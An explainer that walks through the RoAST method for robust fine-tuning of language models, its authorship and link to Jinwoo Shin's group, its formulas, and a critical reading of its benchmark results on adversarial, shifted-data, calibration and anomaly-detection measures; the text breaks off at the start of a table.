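# RoAST and the work of Jinwoo Shin's group on robust fine-tuned language models

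## What RoAST is and how Jinwoo Shin is connected to it

RoAST, short for "Robustifying Language Models via Adversarial Perturbation with Selective Training", is a method for fine-tuning language models. Fine-tuning means taking a model that has already learned from a large body of text and training it further on labelled examples of one task. RoAST is meant to make the resulting model robust, which here means accurate on text unlike its training examples and less confident where it is likely to be wrong. Kim, Mao and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *RoAST* and tested it on two tasks, sentiment classification (deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, for example) and entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

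Developers usually judge a fine-tuned model by its accuracy on a validation set, which contains labelled examples from the same source as the training data that were not used in training. A model can score well on this set and still fail badly on other data. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) showed how this happens in entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models had learned a shortcut, which was to answer that the second sentence follows whenever all its words also appear in the first. This shortcut works on most ordinary examples but fails on "The lawyer beside the judge laughed" and "The judge laughed". McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, with many cases in which this and similar shortcuts give the wrong answer. Models trained on MNLI, a standard entailment dataset, did very poorly on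 HANS, including BERT, which was state of the art at the time.

Reliance on shortcuts is only one such weakness. By 2023 researchers had remedies for several, but they had mostly developed and tested them one weakness at a time. Kim and colleagues wanted a single fine-tuning method that would help with all of these weaknesses. RoAST makes small, deliberately harmful changes to the training text and, at each step, updates only some of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output.

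### Who wrote the paper

Jinwoo Shin is not one of RoAST's ten authors. The first author is Jaehyung Kim, whose listed affiliation was the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST). Yuning Mao, Rui Hou, Hanchao Yu, Davis Liang, Qifan Wang and Madian Khabsa were at Meta AI, Pascale Fung at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), Fuli Feng at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), and Lifu Huang at Virginia Tech. RoAST appeared in December 2023 in the *Findings* volume of EMNLP, a large conference on language processing.

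Shin is connected to RoAST through Kim, who was Shin's doctoral student at KAIST but did this work as an intern at Meta AI. Kim's personal website says the internship ran from May to August 2022 and was with Khabsa, the paper's last author. The site also lists Shin as a co-author of many of Kim's other papers, including one at another language conference in 2023. Shin did not co-author RoAST, apparently just because Kim did the work at Meta.

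Shin holds an endowed chair at KAIST, in its graduate school of AI and its school of electrical engineering. According to the *Jinwoo Shin* page of Shin's Algorithmic Intelligence Laboratory (ALINLAB), Shin earned a doctorate in mathematics at MIT in 2010, first worked on applied probability and theoretical computer science, and turned to machine learning after joining KAIST in 2013. According to ALINLAB's *News* page, Kim defended a thesis at KAIST in December 2023, so the paper came out in Kim's last weeks as a student. Kim has since become an assistant professor at Yonsei University.

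Kim and colleagues also cite four studies that Shin co-authored, on detecting unfamiliar inputs, text classifiers that rely on keywords, altering training text to get more out of it, and misleading cues in training data. The citations give background or point to related problems. RoAST's training procedure uses no component from these studies, and the experiments do not compare RoAST with any of their methods.

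### What fine-tuning does

The language models in these experiments have hundreds of millions of parameters, which pre-training has already set to useful values. For fine-tuning, a developer adds a small output layer that converts the model's representation of a text into one probability per label, say 0.93 for "positive" and 0.07 for "negative". The label with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability serves as the model's confidence. The training program then computes a loss, a number that grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks, and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it. It repeats this over the whole training set several times.

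Vanilla fine-tuning is this procedure with nothing added, and Kim and colleagues use it as the baseline for every figure they report. They trained sentiment models on SST-2, which has about 67,000 labelled examples from film reviews, and entailment models on MNLI, which has about 393,000 sentence pairs.

The loss does not account for why a model predicts the right label, so training reinforces any shortcut that lowers it. Training can also overwrite general knowledge from pre-training, because the loss covers one narrow task and doesn't measure damage outside it. Each half of RoAST targets one of these problems. The disturbances make it harder to lower the loss using fragile cues, and the restricted updates are meant to protect what the model had already learned.

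### Four kinds of robustness

Distribution-shift generalization is a model's accuracy on data for the same task from a different source than its training data. For example, a model trained to classify sentiment in film reviews should also classify an angry restaurant review as negative.

Adversarial robustness is accuracy on text that someone has altered or written to make a model err. A model that labels "a dull film" negative should not switch to positive when the phrase becomes "a tedious film". *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that searches for such alterations automatically, both in classification tasks such as sentiment analysis and in entailment. It works under "black-box" conditions, where the attacker can see a model's outputs but not its internals.

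Calibration concerns confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: if a model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 each, about 80 should be correct. A weather forecaster whose "80% chance of rain" comes true on eight days out of ten is calibrated in just this sense. The usual summary number is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the $n$ predictions:

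$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A lower ECE is better, and zero is perfect. Suppose a model is 90% confident in every prediction and right 80% of the time. All predictions fall in one bin, and the ECE is 10 points. Now suppose 60 of 100 predictions are like that, while the other 40 have 60% confidence and are right 65% of the time. The gaps are 10 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but these errors don't cancel because the formula uses the absolute value of each gap.

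A useless model can have a low ECE, which is a reason to read calibration alongside accuracy. For example, on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a model that always answered "positive" with 50% confidence would have an ECE of zero.

Anomaly detection is the ability to separate inputs that resemble the training data from those that don't. For example, a sentiment model should be less confident about a post from a technical newsgroup than about a film review, because none of its labels fits the post. Kim and colleagues measure this ability with a simple technique whose standard reference is Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The technique uses the highest label probability as a score and treats a low score as a sign that the input is unlike the training data.

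The measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen foreign one. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. With vanilla fine-tuning on SST-2, RoBERTa-large, one of the models in the experiments, reached 86.72%, so the familiar input, a film review, got the higher score in about 87 of 100 such pairs.

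AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas ECE depends on their actual values, so a model's confidence can be consistently far too high and still help detect unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%, an absurd probability for images that contain no digits. Real digits tended to score even higher, though, and the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 90.

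### The headline figures and how to read them

Kim and colleagues report that RoAST achieves an average relative improvement of 18.39% on sentiment and 7.63% on entailment over vanilla fine-tuning. Both figures are for RoBERTa-large, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds.

These are not percentage points of accuracy. For each measure, the relative improvement is the share of the distance between the vanilla score and a perfect score that the new method covers:

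$$\Delta_s = \frac{s - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{max}} - s_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $s$ is the new method's score, $s_{\text{base}}$ the vanilla score and $s_{\text{max}}$ the perfect score, which is 100 for accuracy and AUROC and 0 for ECE. If accuracy rises from 90 to 92, the method gains 2 of the 10 missing points, so the relative improvement is 20%. A rise from 50 to 52 is an improvement of only 4%. For ECE, a fall from 10 to 8 is also a 20% improvement. The headline figure is the plain average of five such numbers, one for validation accuracy and one for each of the four kinds of robustness.

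Kim and colleagues had a fair reason for choosing this measure, since the five scores have different scales and the one with the largest numbers could dominate a simple average. But the measure gives a lot of weight to small changes near the top of a scale, a risk of "amplification" that they acknowledge. On SST-2, RoAST raised validation accuracy from 96.29 to 96.87. That gain of 0.58 points is about five sentences in a validation set of 872, but it counts as 15.6% because it covers that share of the remaining distance to 100. Accuracy on adversarial text rose by 6.27 points, more than ten times as much, and that counts as 18.6%. Most people who had to deploy the model would not consider the two gains nearly equal, as they are under this formula.

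It helps to put the results back into points. If one turns ECE around (100 minus ECE, so that higher is better) and takes the ordinary average of the five scores, RoAST moves RoBERTa-large from 86.80 to 89.35 on sentiment and from 76.47 to 77.63 on entailment. So 18.39% corresponds to about two and a half points, and 7.63% to a little over one. (An appendix to the paper gives the 76.47 and 77.63 figures but attributes them to the sentiment task. They match the entailment scores, so this looks like a labelling slip, and it makes the sentiment gain look smaller than it was.)

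The measure also has no lower bound, and a method that does worse than vanilla fine-tuning gets a negative value. Kim and colleagues write that each relative improvement lies between 0 and 1, but several rival methods in their results have negative averages.

| Change from vanilla fine-tuning | Points gained | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from 90 to 92 (invented example) | 2.00 | 20% |
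| Accuracy from 50 to 52 (invented example) | 2.00 | 4% |
| RoAST, validation accuracy on SST-2 | 0.58 | 15.6% |
| RoAST, adversarial accuracy on SST-2 | 6.27 | 18.6% |
| RoAST, average of all five measures, sentiment | 2.55 | 18.39% |
| RoAST, average of all five measures, entailment | 1.16 | 7.63% |

The remaining main claim is that the gains hold across six language models released between 2018 and 2021: BERT-large, RoBERTa-large, ALBERT-xxlarge, XLNet-large, ELECTRA-large and DeBERTa-large. RoAST outperformed vanilla fine-tuning on both tasks for every model, with gains ranging from 3.30% for XLNet-large on entailment to 30.62% for ALBERT-xxlarge on sentiment.

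The numbers in the paper's main comparison of the six models are larger because Kim and colleagues measure every model against vanilla BERT-large, the oldest of the group, to find which is the most robust overall. In that comparison, DeBERTa-large scores 52.23% on sentiment with RoAST, but it already scores 40.21% with vanilla fine-tuning, so most of that score comes from the advantage of a newer model over an older one. Measured against its own vanilla version, DeBERTa-large gains 18.90% with RoAST.

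## How RoAST trains a model, and the tests of its parts

Both parts of RoAST, the disturbed text and the restricted updates, depend on gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to a number is how fast the loss rises as that number increases, so vanilla fine-tuning lowers the loss by moving every parameter slightly against its gradient.

### Disturbing the text

A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the model works on. RoAST disturbs these numbers and leaves the words alone. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, $g_x$, and takes a single step in the direction that makes the loss larger:

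$$\tilde{x} = x + \delta \cdot \frac{g_x}{\lVert g_x \rVert_\infty}$$

Here $\lVert g_x \rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute value in the gradient, and Kim and colleagues set the step size $\delta$ to 0.1. The number the loss is most sensitive to therefore changes by 0.1, and the others change in proportion to their gradients. If the gradient is (0.02, −0.05, 0.01), dividing by 0.05 and multiplying by 0.1 gives changes of 0.04, −0.10 and 0.02.

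Kim and colleagues chose this embedding perturbation over swapping words partly for speed. Finding a harmful substitute word requires searching through discrete options, and even a fairly simple search method takes 15% more time per training step. Swapping a word is also a bigger change than perturbing its embedding, and training on swapped words often lowers accuracy on ordinary text.

The model then processes both versions of the text, and the training loss has three parts:

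$$L_{\text{train}} = L_{\text{task}}(x, y) + L_{\text{task}}(\tilde{x}, y) + \lambda L_{\text{cons}}(x, \tilde{x})$$

The first two are the usual loss on the original text and on the disturbed copy, both with the correct label $y$. The third penalizes the model for predicting different label probabilities for the two versions. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The result depends on which distribution comes first, so RoAST computes it in both orders and adds the two values.

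Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the original review and 0.6 on the disturbed one. The two task losses are the negative logarithms of these probabilities, 0.105 and 0.511, and the consistency part is 0.538. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the total is about 0.67. Most of this total comes from the task loss on the disturbed copy, so training can reduce the loss most there. Kim and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 for $\lambda$.

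### Choosing which parameters to update

Disturbed text raises the loss, and a higher loss can lead to larger updates, which may overwrite what the model learned in pre-training. This is why Kim and colleagues added selective training. It starts by giving each parameter $\theta$ an importance score, the sum of its squared gradients over the training data $D$:

$$s(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)\in D} |g(\theta)|^2$$

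A parameter scores high if changing it would often have made a large difference to the loss, in either direction. The score is closely related to Fisher information, a standard statistical measure of how much information the data provide about a parameter. Computing the score exactly would require an extra pass over the data each time. Instead, RoAST uses the gradients already computed during one epoch (one pass through the training set) to choose parameters for the next. The score is approximate because the model changes during the epoch. For the first epoch, RoAST gathers gradients with the ordinary loss before training starts.

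RoAST then ranks all the parameters and spreads the ranks evenly between 0 for the least important and 1 for the most important. Only the order counts. A logistic function, which is a smoothed step, converts each rank $\tilde{s}$ into a probability of being updated. In the form that Kim and colleagues printed, it reads:

$$p(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(2\beta(\tilde{s}(\theta) - \alpha)\bigr)}$$

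The setting $\alpha$ is the "masking ratio", roughly the share of parameters to hold still, and $\beta$ controls how sharp the step is. For each parameter RoAST draws a mask value $m$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and then updates the model with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \cdot \frac{m(\theta)}{p(\theta)} \cdot g(\theta)$$

A parameter whose mask value is 0 keeps its value until the next draw. Its gradients still count toward the next ranking, so it can be updated under a later mask. RoAST draws a new mask once per epoch. On SST-2, with batches of 16 examples, each mask applies to about 4,200 updates, and a ten-epoch run uses only ten masks. Kim and colleagues found that RoAST works without dividing by $p$, and sometimes works better.

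The printed formula for $p$ gives important parameters a lower probability of being updated, which contradicts the paper's description of training as concentrated on the parameters that matter most for the task. The example command that Kim and colleagues published with their code sets $\alpha$ to 0.9 and $\beta$ to 10. At those values, the top-ranked parameter has a 0.12 chance of an update, and the lowest-ranked one is practically certain to get one.

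Reversing the sign inside the exponential fixes this. The top-ranked parameter then has a 0.88 chance of being updated, and RoAST updates about 11% of all parameters, which fits a masking ratio of 0.9. As printed, the formula would update about 89%. The reversed form also matches Kim and colleagues' remark that a very large $\beta$ reproduces the hard cut-off of earlier methods. *Raise a Child in Large Language Model* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of these methods, Child-Tuning, whose task-specific version updates only the parameters with the highest scores.

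So this is very probably a sign error in the printed formula and not in the experiments. That conclusion is based on arithmetic and the paper's wording, without a check of the code. The file `roast_optim.py`, which holds part of the implementation, should settle it. The values below are the formula's results at $\alpha$ = 0.9 for each $\beta$ that Kim and colleagues tried.

| $\beta$ | Top-ranked parameter's chance, as printed | Same, sign reversed | Share of parameters updated, sign reversed | Largest value of $1/p$, sign reversed |
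|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 32% | 7 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 13% | about 8,100 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 11% | about 66 million |

Kim and colleagues tried $\alpha$ values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 for sentiment and 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7 for entailment, because keeping more of the model's parameters fixed had worked better for sentiment.

### What the theory covers

Xu and colleagues proved a theorem about masks that keep every gradient with the same probability. Kim and colleagues extend it in a corollary to masks with a different probability for each parameter. They show that the masked gradient is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the original gradient over many random masks. They also give an upper bound on its covariance, a measure of how widely it scatters around that average.

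It's easy to see why the first part holds. If a parameter has a gradient of 2 and an update probability of 0.25, its masked gradient is 0 three times out of four and 2/0.25 = 8 the fourth time, which averages to 2. For the second part, let the unmasked gradient have mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. The variance of the masked gradient is then

$$\frac{v}{p} + \frac{(1-p)\,\mu^2}{p}$$

In the example, with $v$ = 0, this comes to 12, a standard deviation of about 3.5 around a gradient of 2.

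The corollary's mathematics is sound, but it does little to explain why RoAST would make a model more robust. The objections here come from analyzing the corollary, not from the experiments. The mask is meant to keep the model near its pre-trained state, but an unbiased mask leaves the expected update unchanged, so unbiasedness gives no reason to expect the model to move less. The mask is also unbiased only when the optional scaling is on.

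The bound also doesn't give much assurance that the masked gradient won't be "too volatile", though Kim and colleagues take it that way. It grows with $1/p$, where $p$ is the update probability of the parameter least likely to be updated. With the sign reversed, $1/p$ is about 66 million at the settings in the example command, which switches scaling on. At $\beta$ = 1 it is only about 7, but the mask is then hardly selective, since even the top-ranked parameter has little more than an even chance of being updated. Also, one mask stays in force for a whole epoch, so its random errors can't average out from one update to the next. Xu and colleagues treated the extra variance as a benefit, arguing that it pushes a model toward solutions that generalize better.

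The theorem also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, where the update is proportional to the gradient, but Kim and colleagues trained their models with AdamW. This gap may matter more. AdamW divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's recent gradients, so if all of those gradients become four times as large, the update barely changes. Within an epoch, $1/p$ is a constant factor of this kind, so AdamW should cancel most of it, provided that RoAST masks the gradients before AdamW processes them, as Child-Tuning does.

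In that case, a parameter with an update probability of 0.25 gets normal-sized updates in about a quarter of the epochs and almost none in the rest. On average, it moves about a quarter as far as it otherwise would. This would keep the model near its starting point, a form of bias that the corollary rules out under its assumptions. It might also be why the scaling turned out to be unnecessary. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that no theory yet explains why masking improves calibration and anomaly detection.

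### Removing and replacing the parts

The main experimental evidence for the design comes from tests in which Kim and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SST-2 with some of RoAST's parts removed. One variant used a hard threshold, which always updates the parameters above a cut-off and never the others. Another multiplied gradients by an importance weight instead of masking any of them. The last column below gives the same results in ordinary points, averaged over the five measures.

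| Variant, sentiment task | Average relative improvement | Average points gained |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation alone | 13.70% | 1.88 |
| Hard threshold alone | 13.80% | 1.84 |
| Perturbation and importance weighting | 12.28% | 1.93 |
| Perturbation and hard threshold | 15.83% | 2.23 |
| Full RoAST (perturbation and random mask) | 18.39% | 2.55 |

Perturbation and selective training each help, but their benefits overlap a lot. Each achieves almost 14% alone, and together they reach about 16%. Selective training without perturbation raises adversarial accuracy from 66.30 to 70.25, slightly more than perturbation does alone (69.90). This doesn't fit the idea that one part handles attacks and the other protects old knowledge.

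Replacing the hard threshold with a random mask adds another 2.56 percentage points of relative improvement. Kim and colleagues say this is because a hard threshold distorts the overall direction of the update, while a random mask occasionally updates parameters that would otherwise be left out. That may be right, but the gain is only about a third of a point in absolute terms, averaged over three runs. Part of it comes from a rise in validation accuracy from 96.71 to 96.87, a difference of between one and two sentences out of 872. Calibration got slightly worse, with ECE rising from 5.14 to 5.45.

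To test whether a parameter's importance matters, Kim and colleagues changed only how RoAST ranks parameters. One version ranked them at random, and another reversed the ranking to favor unimportant ones.

| Ranking used for the mask | Sentiment | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Important parameters favored (RoAST) | 18.39% | 7.63% |
| Random | 14.88% | 1.67% |
| Unimportant parameters favored | 7.26% | 0.44% |

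The order is the same on both tasks, which is decent evidence that the importance score is informative. Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Child-Tuning, where choosing the lowest-scoring parameters was clearly worse than choosing at random.

RoAST's advantage over *random* masks looks narrower on the individual measures. On sentiment, random masks did slightly better on adversarial accuracy (72.68 against 72.57) and ECE (5.19 against 5.45). Nearly all of RoAST's lead comes from validation accuracy (96.87 against 96.22), a difference of about six sentences. Validation accuracy is the only one of the five measures that isn't about robustness, and Kim and colleagues also used the validation set to choose their settings. On entailment, about 90% of the lead comes from anomaly detection, with an AUROC of 93.25 against 91.13. If ranking by importance protected robustness in general, its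 advantage would probably appear on the same measures in both tasks.

The entailment results also give a reason not to mask at random. Perturbation alone achieved 5.72%, and adding a random mask worsened that result, while adding RoAST's mask improved it somewhat.

Kim and colleagues also tried selective training with word swaps instead of embedding perturbations. Word swaps alone gave an average relative improvement of 5.37% on sentiment classification. Adding selective training, with settings carried over from the embedding version, raised this to 8.73%. Adversarial accuracy rose from 70.37 to 72.12, and validation accuracy regained most of what it had lost with word swaps alone. So selective training can help with more than one kind of perturbation, although here it slightly worsened calibration and accuracy on data from other sources.

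### Does the model stay closer to its pre-trained state?

Kim and colleagues checked this by comparing the internal representations of the pre-trained and fine-tuned models using centered kernel alignment, a similarity score for neural networks. They averaged the score over layers and training epochs for a weak and a strong version of the training. The strong version gives the consistency part of the loss a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.01 and doesn't enlarge the perturbation. With perturbation alone, the strong version moved the model further from its starting point. RoAST prevented much of this movement and also produced more robust models.

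This supports the claim that selective training limits drift. It is weaker evidence that limiting drift causes the robustness, since the comparison covers only RoAST and perturbation alone. Random masks should also limit drift, so a similarity score for them would help separate the effect of limiting drift from that of choosing the right parameters.

Kim and colleagues also ran vanilla fine-tuning, which doesn't restrain changes to the parameters, on SST-2 for 100 epochs with a constant learning rate. Their normal runs had 10 epochs and a declining rate. Validation accuracy fell from 96.29 to 93.31, adversarial accuracy from 66.30 to 58.28, and AUROC from 86.72 to 67.61. They conclude that preserving the pretrained parameters is critical for robustness. The result fits that view, but such long training also overfits the model to its examples, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect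 of overfitting from that of losing the pretrained parameters.

Kim and colleagues also examined how the masks change during training, by dividing the number of parameters that two masks share by the number that appear in either. SST-2 masks became less like the initial one as training went on, and masks for SST-2 and MNLI had little in common. They interpret this as RoAST adapting to each task, but some of the difference must be chance. At $\alpha$ = 0.9 and $\beta$ = 10, with the sign reversed, two masks drawn from the same ranking would have an overlap of only about 0.41 on this measure, so 0.41 is the right baseline at those settings, rather than 1.

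## How the robustness benchmark was built and what it showed

To compare methods on all four kinds of robustness, Kim and colleagues assembled a benchmark from existing datasets and added some adversarial texts of their own. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SST-2 or MNLI, three times per method with different random seeds, and tested each model on every dataset for its task.

| Measure | Sentiment (trained on SST-2) | Entailment (trained on MNLI) |
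|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 872 sentences | about 20,000 sentence pairs |
| Distribution shift | 5 sets: Yelp, Amazon, IMDB, edited IMDB reviews, poetry | 7 sets, including HANS |
| Adversarial robustness | 5 sets: two from TextFooler, two from DynaSent, one from AdvGLUE | 9 sets: four from TextFooler, three from ANLI, two from AdvGLUE |
| Calibration | average ECE over 11 sets | average ECE over 18 sets |
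| Anomaly detection | 6 foreign sets | 5 foreign sets |

The calibration figure is the average expected calibration error (ECE) over the validation, shifted and adversarial sets, so it requires no new data. For anomaly detection, the out-of-domain texts include news, image captions, newsgroup posts and question pairs. Text from each task's training domain also serves as out-of-domain text for the other task. Two of the five shifted sentiment sets contain film reviews, as SST-2 does, so part of that shift is fairly mild.

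The adversarial sets were made in three ways. Kim and colleagues generated some by running TextFooler, a word-substitution attack, against vanilla BERT and vanilla RoBERTa. DynaSent and ANLI come from several rounds in which people looked for examples that fooled a model and developers then trained a stronger one. For AdvGLUE, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 attack methods to standard datasets. They kept a machine-altered text only if at least four of the five people who checked it gave it its original label.

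The benchmark compared RoAST with vanilla fine-tuning and twelve other techniques. Eight of these disturb the model or its input during training. WordDrop, for example, deletes words at random, while FreeLB and SMART perturb embeddings, as RoAST does. The other four are meant to preserve what the model learned in pre-training. Weight consolidation, for example, penalizes changes to the pre-trained parameter values, while LP-FT trains only the output layer at first and then the whole model. RIFT, one of the eight, is meant to do both. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) designed it in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* to train on disturbed text while keeping the model's internal features informative about those of the pre-trained model.

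### The headline figures in parts

The "gap closed" column below is a calculation from the published scores. It gives the relative improvement on each measure.

| Task and measure | Vanilla | RoAST | Gap closed | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: validation accuracy | 96.29 | 96.87 | 15.6% | 96.86 (SMART) |
| Sentiment: shifted data | 91.79 | 92.38 | 7.2% | 92.15 (weight consolidation) |
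| Sentiment: adversarial text | 66.30 | 72.57 | 18.6% | 72.48 (LP-FT) |
| Sentiment: ECE (lower is better) | 7.11 | 5.45 | 23.3% | 4.05 (LP-FT) |
| Sentiment: AUROC | 86.72 | 90.37 | 27.5% | 90.89 (SMART) |
| Entailment: validation accuracy | 89.97 | 90.64 | 6.7% | 90.74 (SMART) |
| Entailment: shifted data | 64.31 | 63.95 | −1.0% | 65.04 (weight consolidation) |
| Entailment: adversarial text | 48.60 | 51.33 | 5.3% | 53.26 (RIFT) |
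| Entailment: ECE (lower is better) | 12.64 | 11.02 | 12.8% | 10.84 (weight consolidation) |
| Entailment: AUROC | 92.09 | 93.25 | 14.7% | 93.83 (perturbation alone) |

The five sentiment figures average about 18.4% and the five entailment figures about 7.7%, which match the published headline figures apart from rounding. Calibration and anomaly detection account for more than half of the sentiment total and about 70% of the entailment total.

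RoAST has the best average on both tasks because it has few bad results. It leads on three of the five sentiment measures and on none of the entailment measures. RIFT, by contrast, has the best adversarial accuracy on entailment but does worse than vanilla fine-tuning on validation accuracy, shifted data and calibration.

### Adversarial text

Kim and colleagues' separate scores for each dataset show that RoAST improved sentiment accuracy on all five adversarial sets, but by very different amounts. The largest gain, 15.3 points on the TextFooler texts made against RoBERTa, was about half of the total. The other gains were 8.8 points on AdvGLUE, 4.0 on the TextFooler texts made against BERT, and 1.6 on each of the two DynaSent sets.

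That set puts vanilla fine-tuning at a disadvantage. TextFooler had searched specifically for words that mislead a vanilla RoBERTa, so a model trained in almost any other way should do better on the texts. Vanilla fine-tuning scored 45.87, the lowest of the 14 methods and at least seven points below every other. SMART (65.31) and RIFT (67.35) both beat RoAST's 61.18. Without this set, RoAST's average adversarial gain on sentiment would still be 4.0 points, compared with 6.3 when it is included.

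Three quarters of the gain on entailment came from the four TextFooler sets. Accuracy fell slightly on the second and third rounds of ANLI, to 28.00% and 25.92%, both below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. WordDrop, which only deletes random words during training, reached an adversarial average of 52.45, about a point above RoAST.

### Data from other sources

RoAST improved on vanilla fine-tuning by a small margin, 0.3 to 1.0 points, on all five shifted sentiment sets. Its lead over weight consolidation is less certain, because weight consolidation did better on the three largest sets (Yelp, IMDB and Amazon), and RoAST's higher average depends on a difference of about five items in a poetry set of 359.

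On entailment, accuracy fell on four of the seven sets, and RoAST's average ranks seventh of the 14 methods. The overall drop of 0.36 points is smaller than the variation between random seeds, which suggests that RoAST made no difference. Accuracy on HANS, the test for word-overlap shortcuts, rose only from 75.70 to 75.82, while FreeLB reached 79.47. If perturbing embeddings and restricting updates discouraged shortcuts in general, one would expect a clear improvement on HANS, and RoAST did not produce one.

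### Calibration

RoAST's average calibration error on sentiment fell from 7.11 to 5.45, but this improvement comes entirely from adversarial text. A calculation from the per-dataset scores gives these averages:

| Sentiment sets | Vanilla ECE | RoAST ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Validation set and five shifted sets | 4.81 | 5.58 |
| Five adversarial sets | 9.87 | 5.30 |
| TextFooler texts made against RoBERTa, alone | 19.73 | 5.13 |

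RoAST made calibration slightly worse on ordinary text. Calibration error on IMDB reviews nearly doubled, from 3.70 to 7.17. The TextFooler set made against RoBERTa again has a large effect, accounting for about 80% of the net improvement in calibration. A model that is often wrong on a set but stays almost as confident will have a high ECE there, so this set counts against vanilla fine-tuning in both adversarial accuracy and calibration.

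The entailment result is better evidence. Average calibration error fell from 12.53 to 10.82 on the nine validation and shifted sets and from 12.76 to 11.21 on the nine adversarial ones, although it rose on eight of the 18 individual sets. For calibration on ordinary sentiment data, LP-FT is the better choice, with an average error of about 3.5 on the six non-adversarial sets.

### Anomaly detection

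On sentiment, AUROC rose by 3.4 to 6.4 points on five of the six foreign sets. It fell by 0.6 points on newsgroup posts, which vanilla fine-tuning already separated well. On entailment, nearly 90% of the gain came from the newsgroup set, which has only 592 posts, and AUROC on the other four sets changed little on balance.

Vanilla fine-tuning also varies widely between runs on this measure. Its three sentiment runs had a standard deviation of 3.60 points, about as large as RoAST's gain, compared with 0.65 for RoAST. With only three runs, the vanilla average could easily be off by two points. RoAST's smaller spread may be a benefit in itself, since a developer usually trains and deploys one model, but most of the rival techniques also reduced the spread.

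### Transferred attacks and direct attacks

Kim and colleagues tested every method on the same transferred adversarial examples, which were made against vanilla models. They never ran TextFooler against a model trained with RoAST. This approach follows *InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), whose results show that a model can score well because it differs from the one the examples were made against. On entailment texts made against RoBERTa-large, vanilla RoBERTa-large scored 24.9, a version trained with the InfoBERT defense scored 50.3, and vanilla BERT-large scored 57.0 with no defense. On texts made against BERT-large, vanilla BERT-large's accuracy was zero.

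Even a new random seed can make this kind of difference. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked a smaller RoBERTa sentiment model with TextFooler, then retrained it twice, changing only the seed.

| Model | Accuracy on the fixed texts | Accuracy when attacked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Original target | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Retrained, first new seed | 41.63 | 5.82 |
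| Retrained, second new seed | 40.91 | 9.34 |

The retrained models were about as vulnerable as the original, but they looked far more robust when tested on the fixed texts. Si and colleagues found the same pattern in models they had trained on adversarial examples, and concluded that researchers should generate new attacks for every model they test. They also cited earlier work in which gradient-based training, a family that includes RoAST's perturbation, failed to defend against textual attacks.

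RoAST's score of 61.18 on the texts made against RoBERTa therefore doesn't estimate how it would do under direct attack. *Is BERT Really Robust?* reports that TextFooler pushed almost all of its targets below 10% accuracy while changing less than 20% of the words. RoAST might hold up better, but nobody can tell from this benchmark. The comparison between methods is fairer than the absolute scores, because none of the rival techniques was the target either. Transferred texts also represent a real threat, since attackers do reuse what worked elsewhere, but they don't show how a model would do against someone who can query it and keep trying.

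Some sentences in unfiltered TextFooler output also lose their original meaning. When Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE, they discarded about 91% of TextFooler's successful attacks on SST-2. Many failed to transfer to other models or changed too many words, and human checkers rejected others as ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Kim and colleagues report no such filtering of their TextFooler texts, so some of the "errors" on those sets may be correct readings of sentences whose sentiment changed.

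### Tuning and small test sets

Kim and colleagues used validation accuracy both to choose each method's settings and as one of the five measures, so the benchmark favors methods with more settings to choose from. RoAST had up to 54 combinations per task, and LP-FT had three. On a validation set of 872 sentences, the best of 54 attempts will tend to score higher than the best of three even if the methods are equally good. The AdvGLUE sentiment texts also aren't fully independent of this tuning, since most of them are altered SST-2 validation sentences.

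Some of the test sets are very small. AdvGLUE's public portion has 148 sentences for sentiment, so RoAST's gain of 8.8 points there means 13 more sentences classified correctly. This is the only adversarial sentiment set on which RoAST beats every rival, and RoAST's lead over LP-FT is one sentence across three runs combined. Each dataset also has equal weight in its average, so the 148 sentences count as much as DynaSent's 4,800, and the 359 poetry items as much as 100,000 Amazon reviews.

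AdvGLUE's creators score submitted models on a larger, hidden test set of 1,420 sentiment items, which provides a partial outside check on the small AdvGLUE set.

| Method, with RoBERTa-large | Public set (148 sentences) | Hidden set (1,420 items) |
|---|---|---|
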